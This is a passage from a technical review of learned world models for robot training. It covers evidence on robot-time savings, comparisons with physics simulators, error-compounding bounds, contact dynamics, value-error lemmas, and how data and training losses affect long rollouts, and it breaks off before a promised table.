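Zhu and colleagues measured the saving on four simulated manipulation tasks. The starting policy succeeded on average 34% of the time. With 128 recorded attempts per task, practice in the video model raised this to 47%. Two methods that learned directly from the attempts reached only 37% and 42% with 1,280 per task, ten times as many. HIL-SERL both collects new attempts and keeps reusing old ones. Neither of these two methods does both, so a stronger baseline might have narrowed the gap.

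Their evidence from a real robot is much weaker. The task was to fit a square block over a peg with five millimetres of clearance. In 30 trials each, the starting policy succeeded 16 times, the better of the two direct methods 18 times and *WMPO* 21 times. *WMPO*'s lead of three to five successes could easily be due to chance. Xue and colleagues later ran *WMPO* on their own arm, where it averaged 69% success over the five tasks, more than HIL-SERL. Training took an average of 547 minutes, all in the video model, but that model had already learned from attempts on the arm.

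Yang and colleagues tested harder tasks with two arms: sorting bricks from a moving conveyor belt, packing and zipping a backpack, and closing a box. In 20 trials of each task, their policy succeeded 85%, 85% and 95% of the time. RECAP, which learned from the same recordings but without imagined practice, succeeded 50%, 40% and 60% of the time, and further training did not help it reach the same success rates. The gains are large and appear on all three tasks, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The imagined practice required no extra time on the robot.

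The method needed 2,286 to 3,063 recorded demonstrations per task. If each took a minute, an assumption made only for illustration, recording them would take 38 to 51 hours. The video model was also pretrained on two large collections of recordings from other robots. In a version of the brick-sorting experiment without that pretraining, success fell from 70% to 15%. Pretraining took about a week on 16 high-end graphics processors, and adapting the model to the tasks took three days on eight more. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method shifts the main burden from the robot to computation.

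*World-Gymnast* used no new robot recordings for its main result. Its policy had learned from BridgeData V2, a public collection of recordings from the type of arm used in the tests. The video model was trained on Open X-Embodiment, which pools data from many kinds of robot. GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, judged whether each imagined attempt succeeded. Sharma and colleagues then tested the policy on real arms, running 50 trials of each of four tasks.

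Average success over the four tasks rose from about 29% to 68%. The advertised 18-fold improvement refers to one task, putting a toy eggplant in a sink, where success rose from 4% to 72%. Success at closing a drawer stayed at 62%. Extra imagined practice starting from an image of the test scene raised drawer-closing success to 100%, but performance on other tasks generally fell. In a later round, Sharma and colleagues collected about 100 real attempts per task to improve the video model, and drawer-closing success reached 95% after further practice in the improved model.

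### The case for a physics simulator

A physics simulator calculates motion from equations, using shapes, masses and friction that engineers enter. Training in one may require no robot data, and it already works well for walking. Smith and colleagues describe a controller for the A1 that another group trained in one day on 1.2 billion simulated samples, equivalent to about four and a half months of experience. Training a controller for an ANYmal robot took 20 minutes. Neither controller used real data for training.

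Smith and colleagues cite several groups that consider simulation essential for legged robots because learning on hardware takes too long. Their own 20-minute result shows that simulation isn't essential, though it may still be the better choice. Even researchers who trained robots from scratch on hardware see a role for simulation. Levy and colleagues plan to start from policies trained in simulation, and Wu and colleagues suggest combining simulators with learning on the robot. Li and colleagues propose combining simulation with a learned model too, using RWM-U and about an hour of real recordings.

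The main drawback of a simulator is the work of building it. Engineers can model a legged robot's body once and then vary the ground, but an arm in a kitchen may handle hundreds of objects, and each has to be modelled. Cloth and other soft materials are especially hard to simulate, while a video model can learn about them from recordings. Simulation can also take a lot of computation. A robotic hand that learned to solve a Rubik's cube needed 13,000 years of simulated experience, which took several months to generate.

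Sharma and colleagues trained the same starting policy separately in their video model and in SIMPLER, a physics simulator with versions of their tasks. On the real arms, the policy trained in the video model did better at opening a drawer (58% against 34%) and at two tasks with the toy eggplant (72% against 32% and 78% against 40%). The policy trained in the simulator did better at closing a drawer (74% against 62%).

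Practice in the simulator used digital copies of the test scenes, an advantage that practice in the video model did not have. However, the policy succeeded so rarely in the simulator that Sharma and colleagues had to replace the success-or-failure reward with partial rewards. The training tasks also differed. The comparison shows that a video model can beat one particular simulator at manipulation, but the result does not apply to walking, where simulators are strongest.

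### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would require every method to use the same robot, starting position, low-level controller, sensors and control rate. For walking, an experiment could give the algorithm from *A Walk in the Park* the same gait generator and motion capture that the Go1 had. The difference between its training time and the Go1's three minutes would then show how much the learned model contributed. The comparison should also include a policy trained in a physics simulator and record the hours engineers spent building and tuning the simulation.

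Results should include the robot time each method needs to reach a fixed level of performance, as well as its final performance. Final performance alone makes it hard to compare methods such as WorldSample and HIL-SERL, whose training stopped at different times with different success rates. Time spent on resets and human corrections should be reported separately, since a method can save robot time without saving much of the supervisor's time.

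Robot time spent on pretraining data is harder to count. A laboratory that downloads the Open X-Embodiment dataset spends none of its own robot time collecting it, and any number of tasks can share the data, so counting all of that time toward one task would be misleading. Leaving it out would credit the world model with savings that came from other people's robots. Reporting new robot time and earlier recordings separately avoids both problems, provided the model-free baseline can learn from the same recordings.

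Both the tests and the training need to be repeated enough times. An experimenter needs about 350 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 70% from one of 60% at the 5% significance level. Most hardware studies run a few dozen. Several independent training runs are also needed to measure how much the outcome varies from one run to the next, because more trials of a single policy don't show this. A walking robot that learns in an hour could complete four runs in an afternoon.

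## Why prediction errors grow along a rollout

A 100-step rollout, like those for ANYmal D, covers much more of what the policy's actions lead to than a single step does. But the model bases each prediction after the first on the previous one, so any error in one carries into the next. Researchers call this compounding error.

### The basic bound

Suppose the robot and the model start in the same state and receive the same sequence of actions. Let δₙ be the distance between the predicted and the true state after n steps. At the next step the model makes a new one-step error of at most e. The old gap also changes size, and it would do so even if the model were perfect from then on, because two different states generally lead to two different next states. If one step of the dynamics can stretch the distance between two states by a factor of at most L, then

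δₙ₊₁ ≤ Lδₙ + e

The gap starts at zero, so it is at most e after one step, e + Le after two and e + Le + L²e after three. After H steps the sum is

e(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = e(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply eH if L is exactly 1. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. The table works the formula for e = 0.01 and H = 100, which is two seconds on a robot that runs at 50 Hz.

| L | Largest possible error after 100 steps |
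|---|---|
| 1.05 | 26 |
| 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 |

If the states are scaled so that their whole normal range is 1, an error of 0.2 may be tolerable, but a bound of 26 is too large to guarantee anything. All three rows have the same one-step error.

A factor of 1.05 is not extreme. A weight on top of a light one-metre stick, once it starts to tip, gets about 6% further from upright every 0.02 seconds. Reducing the one-step error e helps less when L is above 1. With L = 1.05 and e = 0.01, the bound stays below 0.5 for 25 steps, and halving e extends that to only 36. With L = 1, halving e doubles the usable horizon from 50 steps to 100.

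In *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) proved the same bound for systems with random outcomes. They measured the gap by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance the predicted outcomes would have to move to match the true ones. They also showed that L can be the smaller of the robot's and the model's constants. The bound is tight when the dynamics are linear and noise-free, so improving it requires further assumptions.

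Those assumptions are easy to violate in practice. In the proof, e is the largest one-step error over all states and actions, including ones the robot never recorded. Engineers usually measure the average error on held-out recordings, which can be far smaller.

### When the policy reacts to the imagined state

Asadi and colleagues fixed the actions in advance. A policy instead chooses each action based on the imagined state, so once the imagined and real states differ, the actions differ too. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) replace the growth factor L with L(1 + P). P is the most the policy's action can change per unit of change in the state, and L now also covers the effect of a changed action. The growth factor is therefore larger for a policy that reacts sharply to small differences in the state.

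The formula can greatly overestimate the error under a good controller. Suppose a robot's position x changes by u at each step, and the policy u = −0.1x moves it a tenth of the way back to zero. Here L = 1 and P = 0.1, so the growth factor is 1.1, and with e = 0.01 the bound after 100 steps is about 1,378. But each step turns x into 0.9x, both in the model and in reality, so any existing gap between them shrinks by 10% a step and the error never exceeds 0.1. The bound is so loose because the factor of 1.1 also has to cover policies that push the two states apart. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) avoids the problem by treating the policy and the model as one system with a single factor, which would be 0.9 in this example.

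Prediction errors for the same robot can therefore grow when a planner tries out fixed sequences of commands and shrink when a policy balances the imagined robot. The fixed commands are not adjusted along the way, while the policy's balancing also tends to bring the imagined robot back toward the real robot's state.

Timor and colleagues tested how loose their bound is on 525 small artificial problems by comparing it with the actual difference in return between the true system and a slightly wrong model. The bound held every time. At the median it was about 65 times too large, though in the least favourable cases it was almost exact. A gap like this is to be expected, because the bound applies the worst stretch and the worst one-step error at every step, always in the same direction. The bound is useful for finding out what errors depend on, but much less useful for predicting how large they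 will be on a particular robot.

### Three causes that are easy to confuse

L describes the part of error growth that comes from amplifying earlier errors. This amplification happens even if the model is equally accurate everywhere, and it is strong when a robot is close to tipping over.

Errors also grow because a rollout drifts away from the recorded data, and the model's one-step predictions are less accurate in states it never saw in training. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) measured one-step errors along recorded trajectories of simulated robots, restarting from the true state before each prediction. The errors fell as the controllers brought the robots close to their targets. They concluded that a model's accuracy reflects the distribution of its training data, which need not match the states that matter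 for the task.

The effect is easy to add to the recurrence. Suppose the one-step error is e near the recordings and rises by k for each unit of distance from them. If the real robot stays within the recorded states, the imagined one is at most δₙ away from them, and

δₙ₊₁ ≤ (L + k)δₙ + e

Unfamiliar inputs thus have the same mathematical effect as a larger L. With L = 0.95 and k = 0.1, the factor is 1.05, and the bound after 100 steps rises from 0.2 to 26. A rollout of the model may therefore be unstable even though the robot is stable. An engineer can't tell from the growing error alone whether the cause is unfamiliar inputs or a large L.

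Systematic bias is an error that repeats in the same direction at every step. If someone fits a heavier battery to the robot after the training data is recorded, the model will keep predicting that the body sags less than it does. With L = 1, where errors are not amplified, a hundred errors of 0.01 in the same direction add up to 1. A hundred independent errors of that typical size, equally likely to be positive or negative, mostly cancel and leave about 0.1. Two models whose one-step errors have the same average size can therefore differ tenfold in accumulated error at the end of a rollout.

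The remedy depends on which cause dominates. Recordings from the unfamiliar states will reduce the errors there, but they won't remove a bias that comes from something the model cannot observe, such as an unmeasured load. Amplification remains even with excellent data, but its effect is smaller with a lower one-step error, a shorter rollout, a policy that corrects deviations, or a model trained on its own predictions.

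### Contact with the ground

The bound assumes that nearby states have nearby successors. When a foot hits the ground, this assumption fails or holds only with a very large L.

If a robot's foot comes down at 0.5 m/s and is one centimetre lower in reality than in the model, it lands 20 milliseconds earlier than predicted, which is one full control step at 50 Hz. During that step, the real foot has stopped but the predicted foot is still moving, so a position error of one centimetre has caused a velocity error of 0.5 m/s. The model also misses the force that the real leg is already exerting on the body.

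Averaging makes the problem worse. Suppose that in half of similar recordings the foot has already stopped, and in the other half it is still falling at 0.5 m/s. A network trained to minimise squared error will predict the mean, 0.25 m/s, which is wrong in both cases. The next prediction then starts from that incorrect speed.

Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, measured how contact affects prediction error by throwing a simulated ten-centimetre cube onto the floor like a die and varying only the stiffness of the contact. The cube sank up to 40 millimetres into the floor at the softest setting and up to 12 at the hardest, which was still much softer than contact between most real objects. Two throws that start almost identically can end very differently if the cube's centre of mass is on opposite sides of the first corner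 to land.

The networks then predicted 50 steps, about a third of a second, using each prediction as the input for the next. Networks trained on 5,000 throws with hard contact did worse than networks trained on 50 throws with soft contact, so hard contact required at least 100 times as much data for the same accuracy. The physics is part of the difficulty, since even the simulator that generated the data predicts hard contact less well when it starts from slightly noisy measurements. But the simulator's errors over the 50 steps were at least ten times smaller than the networks'. Parmar and colleagues attribute much of the difference to neural networks' tendency to fit the smoothest curve through the data, when the true curve has a near-vertical jump.

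They also found that one-step accuracy was a poor guide to which network to use. Networks with a memory of earlier steps always predicted a single step better than simpler networks did, but their predictions were worse over 50 steps with hard contact.

The experiment is a simulation with no motors or policy, so the factor of 100 doesn't carry over to a walking robot. Real contact is stiffer, which suggests a larger factor, but a robot walking with a regular gait meets a much narrower range of impacts than a tumbling cube.

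One alternative is to build the structure of contact into the model. *ContactNets* (Pfrommer, Halm and Posa, 2020) uses a network to learn the distances between surfaces and the directions of contact, then calculates the jump from the equations of contact. Trained on 60 seconds of real recordings, the model predicted realistic impacts and objects that stick in place without sinking into each other. According to Parmar and colleagues, the method still requires considerable knowledge of the objects, and it covers only dry friction and impacts without bounce.

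Contact can also remove errors. Kong, Payne and colleagues (2023), in *Saltation Matrices*, give the example of balls that fall from scattered positions onto a sloping surface and slide along it without bouncing. Their positions vary in two dimensions before impact but only along the surface afterwards. The saltation matrix calculates such changes by combining the jump with the effect of reaching it earlier or later. Differentiating only the jump omits this timing effect. *Robustifying Model-Based Locomotion by Zero-order Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2024) describes an extension for legged robots that includes uncertainty about the height of the ground.

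In the early-foot example, both feet are on the ground one step later, and the error in the foot's height is gone. The body is still moving at a slightly different speed because one leg began to push sooner. How the body responds to that difference determines whether an impact makes a rollout better or worse overall.

### Is the growth always exponential?

The formula gives exponential growth only when L is above 1, although papers on world models often describe compounding error as exponential. When L is below 1, the bound approaches e/(1 − L), which for L = 0.95 is the 0.2 in the table.

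Lambert and colleagues tested this with a simulated linear system of three state variables. The system's eigenvalue determined whether disturbances died out (below 1) or grew (above 1). They trained networks on 100 trajectories, then fed the networks' predictions back in as input. For stable systems, the error soon levelled off. The error rose quickly as the eigenvalue approached 1, and beyond 1 the trajectories diverged so fast that the researchers could not sensibly plot the errors.

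They then varied the other likely causes. More random noise raised the overall error but didn't make it grow faster. Increasing the number of state variables from 3 to 81 made little difference to the growth as long as the dynamics stayed equally stable. When they didn't keep stability equal, the error grew rapidly because the larger systems amplified disturbances more. The type of network mattered less than the dynamics, and the ranking of the types changed from one simulated robot to another. Lambert and colleagues advise testing several types on each new application.

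The flat curves are less reassuring for two reasons. First, the effect of the actions changed randomly from one trajectory to the next, so no model could have learned it. When the researchers removed the actions, the error fell about a hundredfold. Second, the networks did no better on this system than a rule that always predicts zero, which is useless for control even though its error also levels off. Lambert and colleagues note that in most of their experiments the error levelled off only after the predictions had become too poor to use.

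Their real recordings came from a 27-gram quadrotor and a Unitree A1 walking at a trot. Most of the quadrotor's flights were unstable and ended in a loss of control. Predictions were more accurate with data recorded at a lower control rate, even though the same number of steps then covered a longer time. For the A1, they had 3,800 data points in 50-step episodes and reported no growth rate. Nobody can adjust the stability of a real robot while keeping everything else the same, so the conclusion that the dynamics matter most rests mainly on the simulations.

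Walking is a good counterexample to exponential growth, although it includes the abrupt contacts that make single steps so hard to predict. What counts in a repeating gait is the change in a small deviation over a whole stride. Suppose a stride takes 25 steps, of which one, the landing, triples the deviation and the other 24 each shrink it by 5%. Over the stride the deviation changes by a factor of

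3 × 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.88

so it shrinks. A worst-case bound would use L = 3 at every step. Engineers do this calculation properly with a matrix that carries a deviation through one full cycle, impacts included. Kong and colleagues describe it as the most popular way to assess the stability of periodic systems with jumps, and they cite work that adjusts the timing and shape of the motion to make it stable even without feedback.

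Even a stable gait does not correct errors in timing, such as being slightly ahead in the stride. If the imagined robot's stride is 1% too quick, it will be half a stride ahead after 50 strides, with the wrong feet on the ground, and back in step after 100. The error in the joint angles therefore grows roughly in proportion to time at first, reaches a limit set by the size of the movements, and then falls. A rollout of 100 time steps covers about four half-second strides, over which the imagined robot gets ahead by only 4% of a stride.

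When a robot trips, it leaves its gait, and prediction errors can then grow as they do for the tipping stick. A single growth rate for the whole robot would hide the difference between error growth during the gait and after a trip.

### From wrong states to wrong values

A policy learns from predicted returns, so errors in the dynamics matter to the extent that they distort those returns. The standard result is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002 in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. For a problem with finitely many states, it gives how accurate each transition probability and reward must be for every policy to have nearly the same value in the model as in reality. Kearns and Singh used this to set how often their algorithm had to visit a state before treating it as known.

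Later papers usually state the lemma in a different form. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it for rewards between 0 and 1:

value error ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

Here ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward, and ε_T is the largest error in the next-state probabilities, measured as the sum of absolute differences over all next states. This sum is twice the share of probability that the model misplaces. If the maximum reward is different, the second term scales in proportion to it, as in the version that *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) uses.

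With γ = 0.99, the bound is 100ε_R + 4,950ε_T. The coefficient on the dynamics error ε_T is so large because it contains the square of 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The model can assign some probability to the wrong next states at each step of an effective horizon of roughly 100 steps, and each error can affect up to 100 points of future reward. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this quadratic growth with the horizon a major issue in model learning.

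The highest possible value is also 100, so the standard bound soon becomes meaningless. It counts the same probability as misplaced again and again, until the total exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr instead keep track of how much the predicted and true distributions still overlap, and obtain a bound that nobody can improve:

value error ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

The table compares the two for γ = 0.99 and a perfect reward model.

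| Probability misplaced per step | Standard bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (ε_T = 0.01) | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 1% (ε_T = 0.02) | 99 | 49.7 |
| 5% (ε_T = 0.1) | 495 | 83.2 |

Suppose a robot walks without ever falling and earns 1 point per step, while its model predicts a 0.5% chance at each step of a fall that ends all reward. At 50 Hz, the imagined robot falls after four seconds on average. The true value is 100 and the model's value is 66.9, so the error is the 33.1 given above, or about a third of the true value.

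The lemma fits robots poorly in one respect. If a noise-free model predicts a joint angle of 0.500 and the true angle is 0.501, the two predictions have no overlap at all, and the lemma treats the model as completely wrong. Asadi and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance for this reason, since it would be only 0.001. If the reward changes by at most K per unit of change in the state, their bound on the value error is

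γKe/((1 − γ)(1 − γL))

For γ = 0.99, K = 1 and e = 0.01, the bound is 16.6 when L = 0.95 and 99 when L = 1. The formula requires γL < 1, so L can't exceed about 1.01 here. Above that, errors grow faster than discounting reduces their weight, and no finite bound follows. Timor and colleagues, who add the policy and an imperfect reward model to the formula, leave this case open.

All these results compare a single policy's value in the model with its value in reality. Training, however, searches over many policies and keeps the one that scores best in the model. Lobel and Parr show that the policy that is optimal in the model falls short of the best policy in reality by at most twice the value error, because the model may undervalue the best policy by up to that error and overvalue the chosen one by the same amount.

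### Why a less accurate model favours a shorter horizon

Lowering the discount factor used for planning makes these bounds much smaller, but it also makes the planner neglect later rewards that really do count. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, worked out the trade-off. Let γ be the discount factor by which the designers will judge the policy, and g a smaller one used only for planning. For rewards between 0 and 1, and with high probability, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

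[1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − g)] + [2/(1 − g)²] × √(C/2n)

where n is the number of times the data include each action in each state. The first part is the cost of being short-sighted, and it vanishes when g = γ. The second is the cost of an inaccurate model, which shrinks as data accumulate. With γ = 0.99, lowering g from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the first part from 0 to 90 and cuts the factor in front of the square root from 20,000 to 200. These numbers are too loose for choosing a discount factor, but they show why the best one depends on n.

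The quantity C grows with the number of policies that could be optimal under some possible dynamics, and Jiang and colleagues use it to explain the result as a form of overfitting. At g = 0 the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward and ignores the dynamics, so errors in the learned dynamics can't mislead it. As g rises, more policies could be optimal. With little data, a policy may score best in the model because of chance errors.

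Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. The models learned from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short trajectories of random actions. On average, the best discount factor for planning was well below 0.99 for all four amounts of data, and it rose as the data increased. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later replicated this pattern. Jiang and colleagues also found a similar pattern in a planner that builds a search tree from sampled trajectories. An intermediate tree depth worked best, and the best depth increased with the number of samples.

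Random problems of this kind probably exaggerate how short the horizon should be. Each action leads to one of five states picked at random, so its consequences fade within a few steps and a planner with a short horizon loses little. But a stumbling robot may take half a second or more to hit the ground. At 50 Hz, g = 0.9 gives most of the weight to the next ten steps, a fifth of a second, and a planner that ignores everything after that could choose the movement that starts the fall. Adding a learned estimate of later rewards to the end of a short rollout can help, although that estimate has errors too.

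Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing the discount factor g by cross-validation. The engineer plans with a model fitted to part of the data, evaluates the resulting policy in a model fitted to the rest, and keeps the value of g that does best on average. In their experiments, this came close to the best fixed choice at every amount of data. They warn that a model fitted to a small validation set can itself favour short-sighted policies.

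## Collecting data and training the model for long rollouts

Engineers can limit the growth of errors through the recordings they collect, the structure they give the model and the way they train it.

### What the recordings should contain

A model can fit its training recordings perfectly without learning what the actions do. If the arm in the recordings always closes its gripper at the right moment, the model can predict from the camera image alone that the cup will be lifted, and it may still predict this when a policy closes the gripper too early. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) state formally in *World Models Dream of Success* that a model trained on only one action per situation can match every recorded outcome without distinguishing that action from the alternatives. The recordings therefore need to include different actions taken in similar situations.

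Engineers usually get varied training data by adding random noise to the robot's commands. Levy and colleagues found that this noise made the Unitree Go1 unacceptably erratic, so they ran the policy without noise on the hardware and used random actions only in the imagined rollouts. They credit the physics built into their model for making this possible with so little data, so a model without built-in physics may still need the noise.

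In *SkyJEPA*, Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted a model of a 1.3-kilogram quadrotor that would work in real flight. They avoided the risk to hardware by collecting all their data in simulation. A program generated 20,000 smooth random flight paths of ten seconds each, about 56 hours in total, and two controllers flew them. The researchers simulated 500 versions of the quadrotor, varying its mass, for example, by up to 50% either way.

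The coverage score is the harmonic mean of three scores: one for states and actions, one for the changes from one step to the next, and one for the quadrotor's physical properties. Each is calculated by sorting the data into clusters, then measuring how evenly the data fills them and how many clusters have enough samples. One low score reduces a harmonic mean more than an ordinary average. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 0.25 but an ordinary average of 0.63. As the coverage score rose from 0.01 to 0.94, the model's prediction error fell from 5.4 to 1.4. But the dataset also grew from 1,000 samples to 1.5 million, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from coverage and how much from quantity. Comparing datasets of equal size would separate the two.

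The data must also cover the states that the new policy will visit. The recording that Li and colleagues released with their model of ANYmal D contains 200 seconds of simulated trotting, with about twenty velocity commands and no falls. In an independent audit of that system, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) found that only 12.8% of the velocity commands used in policy training were close to a recorded one. Models trained on this recording almost never predicted a fall, even for policies that fell in every test in a physics simulator.

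### Failures as training data

Failed attempts can harm a policy trained by imitation, but a world model can learn from them. *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) tested this on a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block to a target, by adding 8,000 failed attempts with noisy actions to the training data. Success fell from 15.1% to 13.6% for a policy that imitated the data. It rose from 17.3% to 18.5% on average for policies trained inside a world model, but this gain was smaller than the variation between runs. The added failures also made the world model less likely to predict success when the actions were noisy.

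Xu and colleagues found that models released by other groups often predicted success for actions that fail. To correct this, they took successful demonstrations and altered the actions from some point on, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object early. They then ran the altered versions and trained the model further on the results. On 484 simulated failures held out of this training, a model trained only on the original data rated 80% as likely successes. Adding the altered attempts lowered this to 38% on average over four training runs. They also tested the model on 30 failed attempts by a real arm to pick up and place a cup. After further training on successes alone, the model's predictions looked more like success than failure for 27 of the 30. In two training runs that included altered attempts, this fell to 10 and 12.

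With equal numbers of failures and equal training, the gap between the model's ratings of successful and failing actions was 0.124 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the failures were altered demonstrations, but only 0.014 when they were collected by running a policy. An altered demonstration shares its beginning with a success, so the difference in outcome must come from the actions.

A model can also appear to recognise failures if it predicts failure for everything. On one group of longer tasks, the corrected model rated only 2.5% of failures as likely successes, but it also rated 99.4% of real successes as failures. Even on the tasks where the correction worked best, the share of successes rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%. Anyone who adds failures to the data should therefore also check the predictions for successful actions.

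*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) reports that near misses are especially informative because they look almost the same as successes and policies produce them often. That project used roughly 50 successes and 50 failures per task to adapt a model already trained in simulation. Collecting that many failures is practical when the robot only drops a cup, but not when ANYmal D must be made to fall. Simulation can supply some of the dangerous cases. In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated 62,000 simulated grasps with errors in position, angle or timing, and training on them also improved a model's reconstruction of real failure videos. They found that failed grasps provided information about how objects move when knocked, while successful grasps provided information about how an object stays in the gripper.

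### Matching commands to their effects

States and commands can be recorded correctly but paired wrongly. In the ANYmal D file, each row holds a state and the command that produced it, but the released evaluation code paired each state with the command from the row before, an error of 20 milliseconds. Singh found that this mistake raised the released model's prediction error by 55% one step ahead and by 37% at 32 steps. The training code paired them correctly. If it had made the same mistake, the model would have learned a false delay and repeated it in every rollout.

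Singh found the mistake in the numbers. In every row where the simulated robot was reset, all twelve commands were exactly zero, which the policy network could not have produced. Each row must therefore have paired a state with the command from the step leading up to it, rather than with the policy's response to that state.

Correcting such a problem by sliding the two columns until commands and joint angles match best would be a mistake, because the joints in this recording lag their commands by about 80 milliseconds and the model has to learn that delay. A safer check is to command a sudden movement of one joint and compare the time stamps, provided both come from the same clock.

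The file also joined ten episodes without marking where each began, so 3.5% of the training windows ran from the end of one episode into the start of the next. Singh found no measurable harm to the predictions, but such windows can leak test data into the training set.

### Known equations and learned forces

Engineers already know much of what a robot's model has to predict. Levy and colleagues call their approach Semi-Structured Reinforcement Learning (SSRL), because it uses known equations for the robot's body and learns only the forces that are hard to calculate. The equation of motion is

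M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇) + G(q) = Bτ + τₑ

Here q is the position of the body and joints, q̇ their velocity and q̈ their acceleration. M contains the masses, C the effects of rotation and G the effects of gravity. The motor torques are τ, and B assigns them to the joints. Engineers can calculate all of these from the robot's design and its sensors. The remaining term, τₑ, combines the forces from the ground with friction in the joints.

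A neural network estimates τₑ from the current state, the action and five earlier observations. The program uses this estimate to solve the equation for the acceleration, then calculates what the state will be a hundredth of a second later. That state becomes the input for the next prediction. The network doesn't have to learn that an unsupported body falls or that swinging a leg turns the trunk. It also doesn't need the exact points where the robot touches the ground, which some earlier physics-based models required and which are hard to measure with onboard sensors.

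In simulation, Levy and colleagues compared this semi-structured model with a black-box network, which predicts the next state without any built-in physics. Both learned from three minutes of data. They then reduced the friction and the stiffness of the ground by 25% and ran both models for 20 steps from 400 starting states. The semi-structured model was considerably more accurate. At 100 Hz, 20 steps last only 0.2 seconds, so the test provides little evidence of how accurate the models would be over several seconds.

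Errors in the estimated forces still accumulate along a rollout. The model also needs measurements of every quantity in the equation, and it can't predict an obstacle or a change of floor. A black-box model such as the one for ANYmal D doesn't need masses or geometry, and the same design works on other robots, but it has to learn the physics from data, for which Li and colleagues used six million simulated transitions. Video models can represent objects that nobody has measured, but their structure doesn't guarantee that a cup keeps its shape.

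### Rollouts in latent space

Rao and colleagues argue against predicting the state directly. Their quadrotor model, SkyJEPA, encodes the last half second of states and actions as short codes and predicts how the state code will change. Training compares the predicted codes with the codes of the states that followed, over 20 steps (one second). A network could match these perfectly by giving every state the same code, so a second term in the loss keeps the codes spread out. Another network, trained afterwards, turns the codes into corrections to the quadrotor's acceleration, and basic equations of motion convert these into positions and angles.

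To measure compounding, they divided the error of a rollout after k steps by the error when the model receives the true past states:

compounding ratio = rollout error at step k / error from true states at step k

A ratio of 1 means that the model is no less accurate when it runs on its own predictions. After 60 steps, or three seconds, the ratio was about 2.4 for a network that predicted the state directly and about 1.4 for SkyJEPA. By then, the direct model's error was also growing about twice as fast, by 0.23 per step compared with 0.11 for SkyJEPA. SkyJEPA had the higher ratio over the first ten steps, though both errors were still small. The ratio alone doesn't measure accuracy, since a model that is equally inaccurate either way also has a ratio of 1.

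The average errors along rollouts give a clearer idea of where the improvement came from.

| Model | Position error | Attitude error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the state directly | 8.80 m | 53.4° |
| The same, with a penalty for breaking physical laws | 7.12 m | 49.1° |
| SkyJEPA's codes, ordinary decoder | 5.56 m | 40.2° |
| Codes trained to reconstruct the state, equations of motion | 1.53 m | 5.3° |
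| SkyJEPA's codes, equations of motion | 1.43 m | 4.7° |

Moving to latent space reduced the position error by 37%, and adding the equations of motion reduced the remaining error by 74%. With the equations in place, how the codes were trained made little difference. The table doesn't include a model that predicts in state space with the same equations, as SSRL does, so we can't tell whether the latent space is needed. The loss may also have contributed, because Rao and colleagues describe direct prediction with a one-step loss. If they trained their baseline that way, it wasn't trained on its own predictions, whereas SkyJEPA was.

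In real flights along five test paths, each flown five times, a planner using SkyJEPA also had 26% to 38% less position error than one using the direct model. It did better with a 300-gram payload attached, too. The payload was 23% of the quadrotor's mass, well within the 50% variation in the simulator, although the paper describes it as outside the training data.

### One-step and multi-step losses

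The simplest way to train a model f is to give it a recorded state and action and penalise the distance between its prediction and the next recorded state:

one-step loss = ‖f(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖²

averaged over the recording. A multi-step loss also starts from a recorded state, ŝₜ = sₜ, but then feeds the predictions back in:

ŝₜ₊ₖ = f(ŝₜ₊ₖ₋₁, aₜ₊ₖ₋₁)

multi-step loss = (1/N) Σ αᵏ‖ŝₜ₊ₖ − sₜ₊ₖ‖², for k = 1 to N

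N is the training horizon, and α can give later steps less weight. The actions come from the recording throughout. In teacher forcing, the network may also make a prediction at every step of a recorded sequence, but each prediction starts from the true previous state. This is faster because the computer can make the predictions in parallel, but the network never receives an input containing its own mistakes.

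The multi-step loss puts the most weight on errors that accumulate. Suppose a quantity is constant, but the model multiplies it by 1.02 at each step. The error is 2% after one step and 17% after eight. Because the loss squares the error, the eighth prediction counts about 74 times as much as the first when α is 1. Errors that alternate in direction largely cancel, so they add much less to the loss.

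SSRL's loss covers about four steps and also trains an estimate of the noise. For a single measured quantity, each step contributes

(prediction − measurement)²/σ² + log σ²

where σ² is the variance the network predicts. Claiming a large variance makes the first term small but raises the second, and the sum is lowest when σ² equals the typical squared error. In simulation, the multi-step loss produced better policies than a one-step loss with the semi-structured model, but made little difference with the black-box model.

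The audit found a large difference between training with and without rollouts for the black-box model of ANYmal D, which Li and colleagues train on eight-step rollouts. Singh rebuilt the model, checked that it matched the released code exactly, and trained it both ways on five splits of the data, which together held out each of the ten episodes once. The table divides the error of each alternative by the error of eight-step rollout training, so a number above 1 means rollout training was more accurate.

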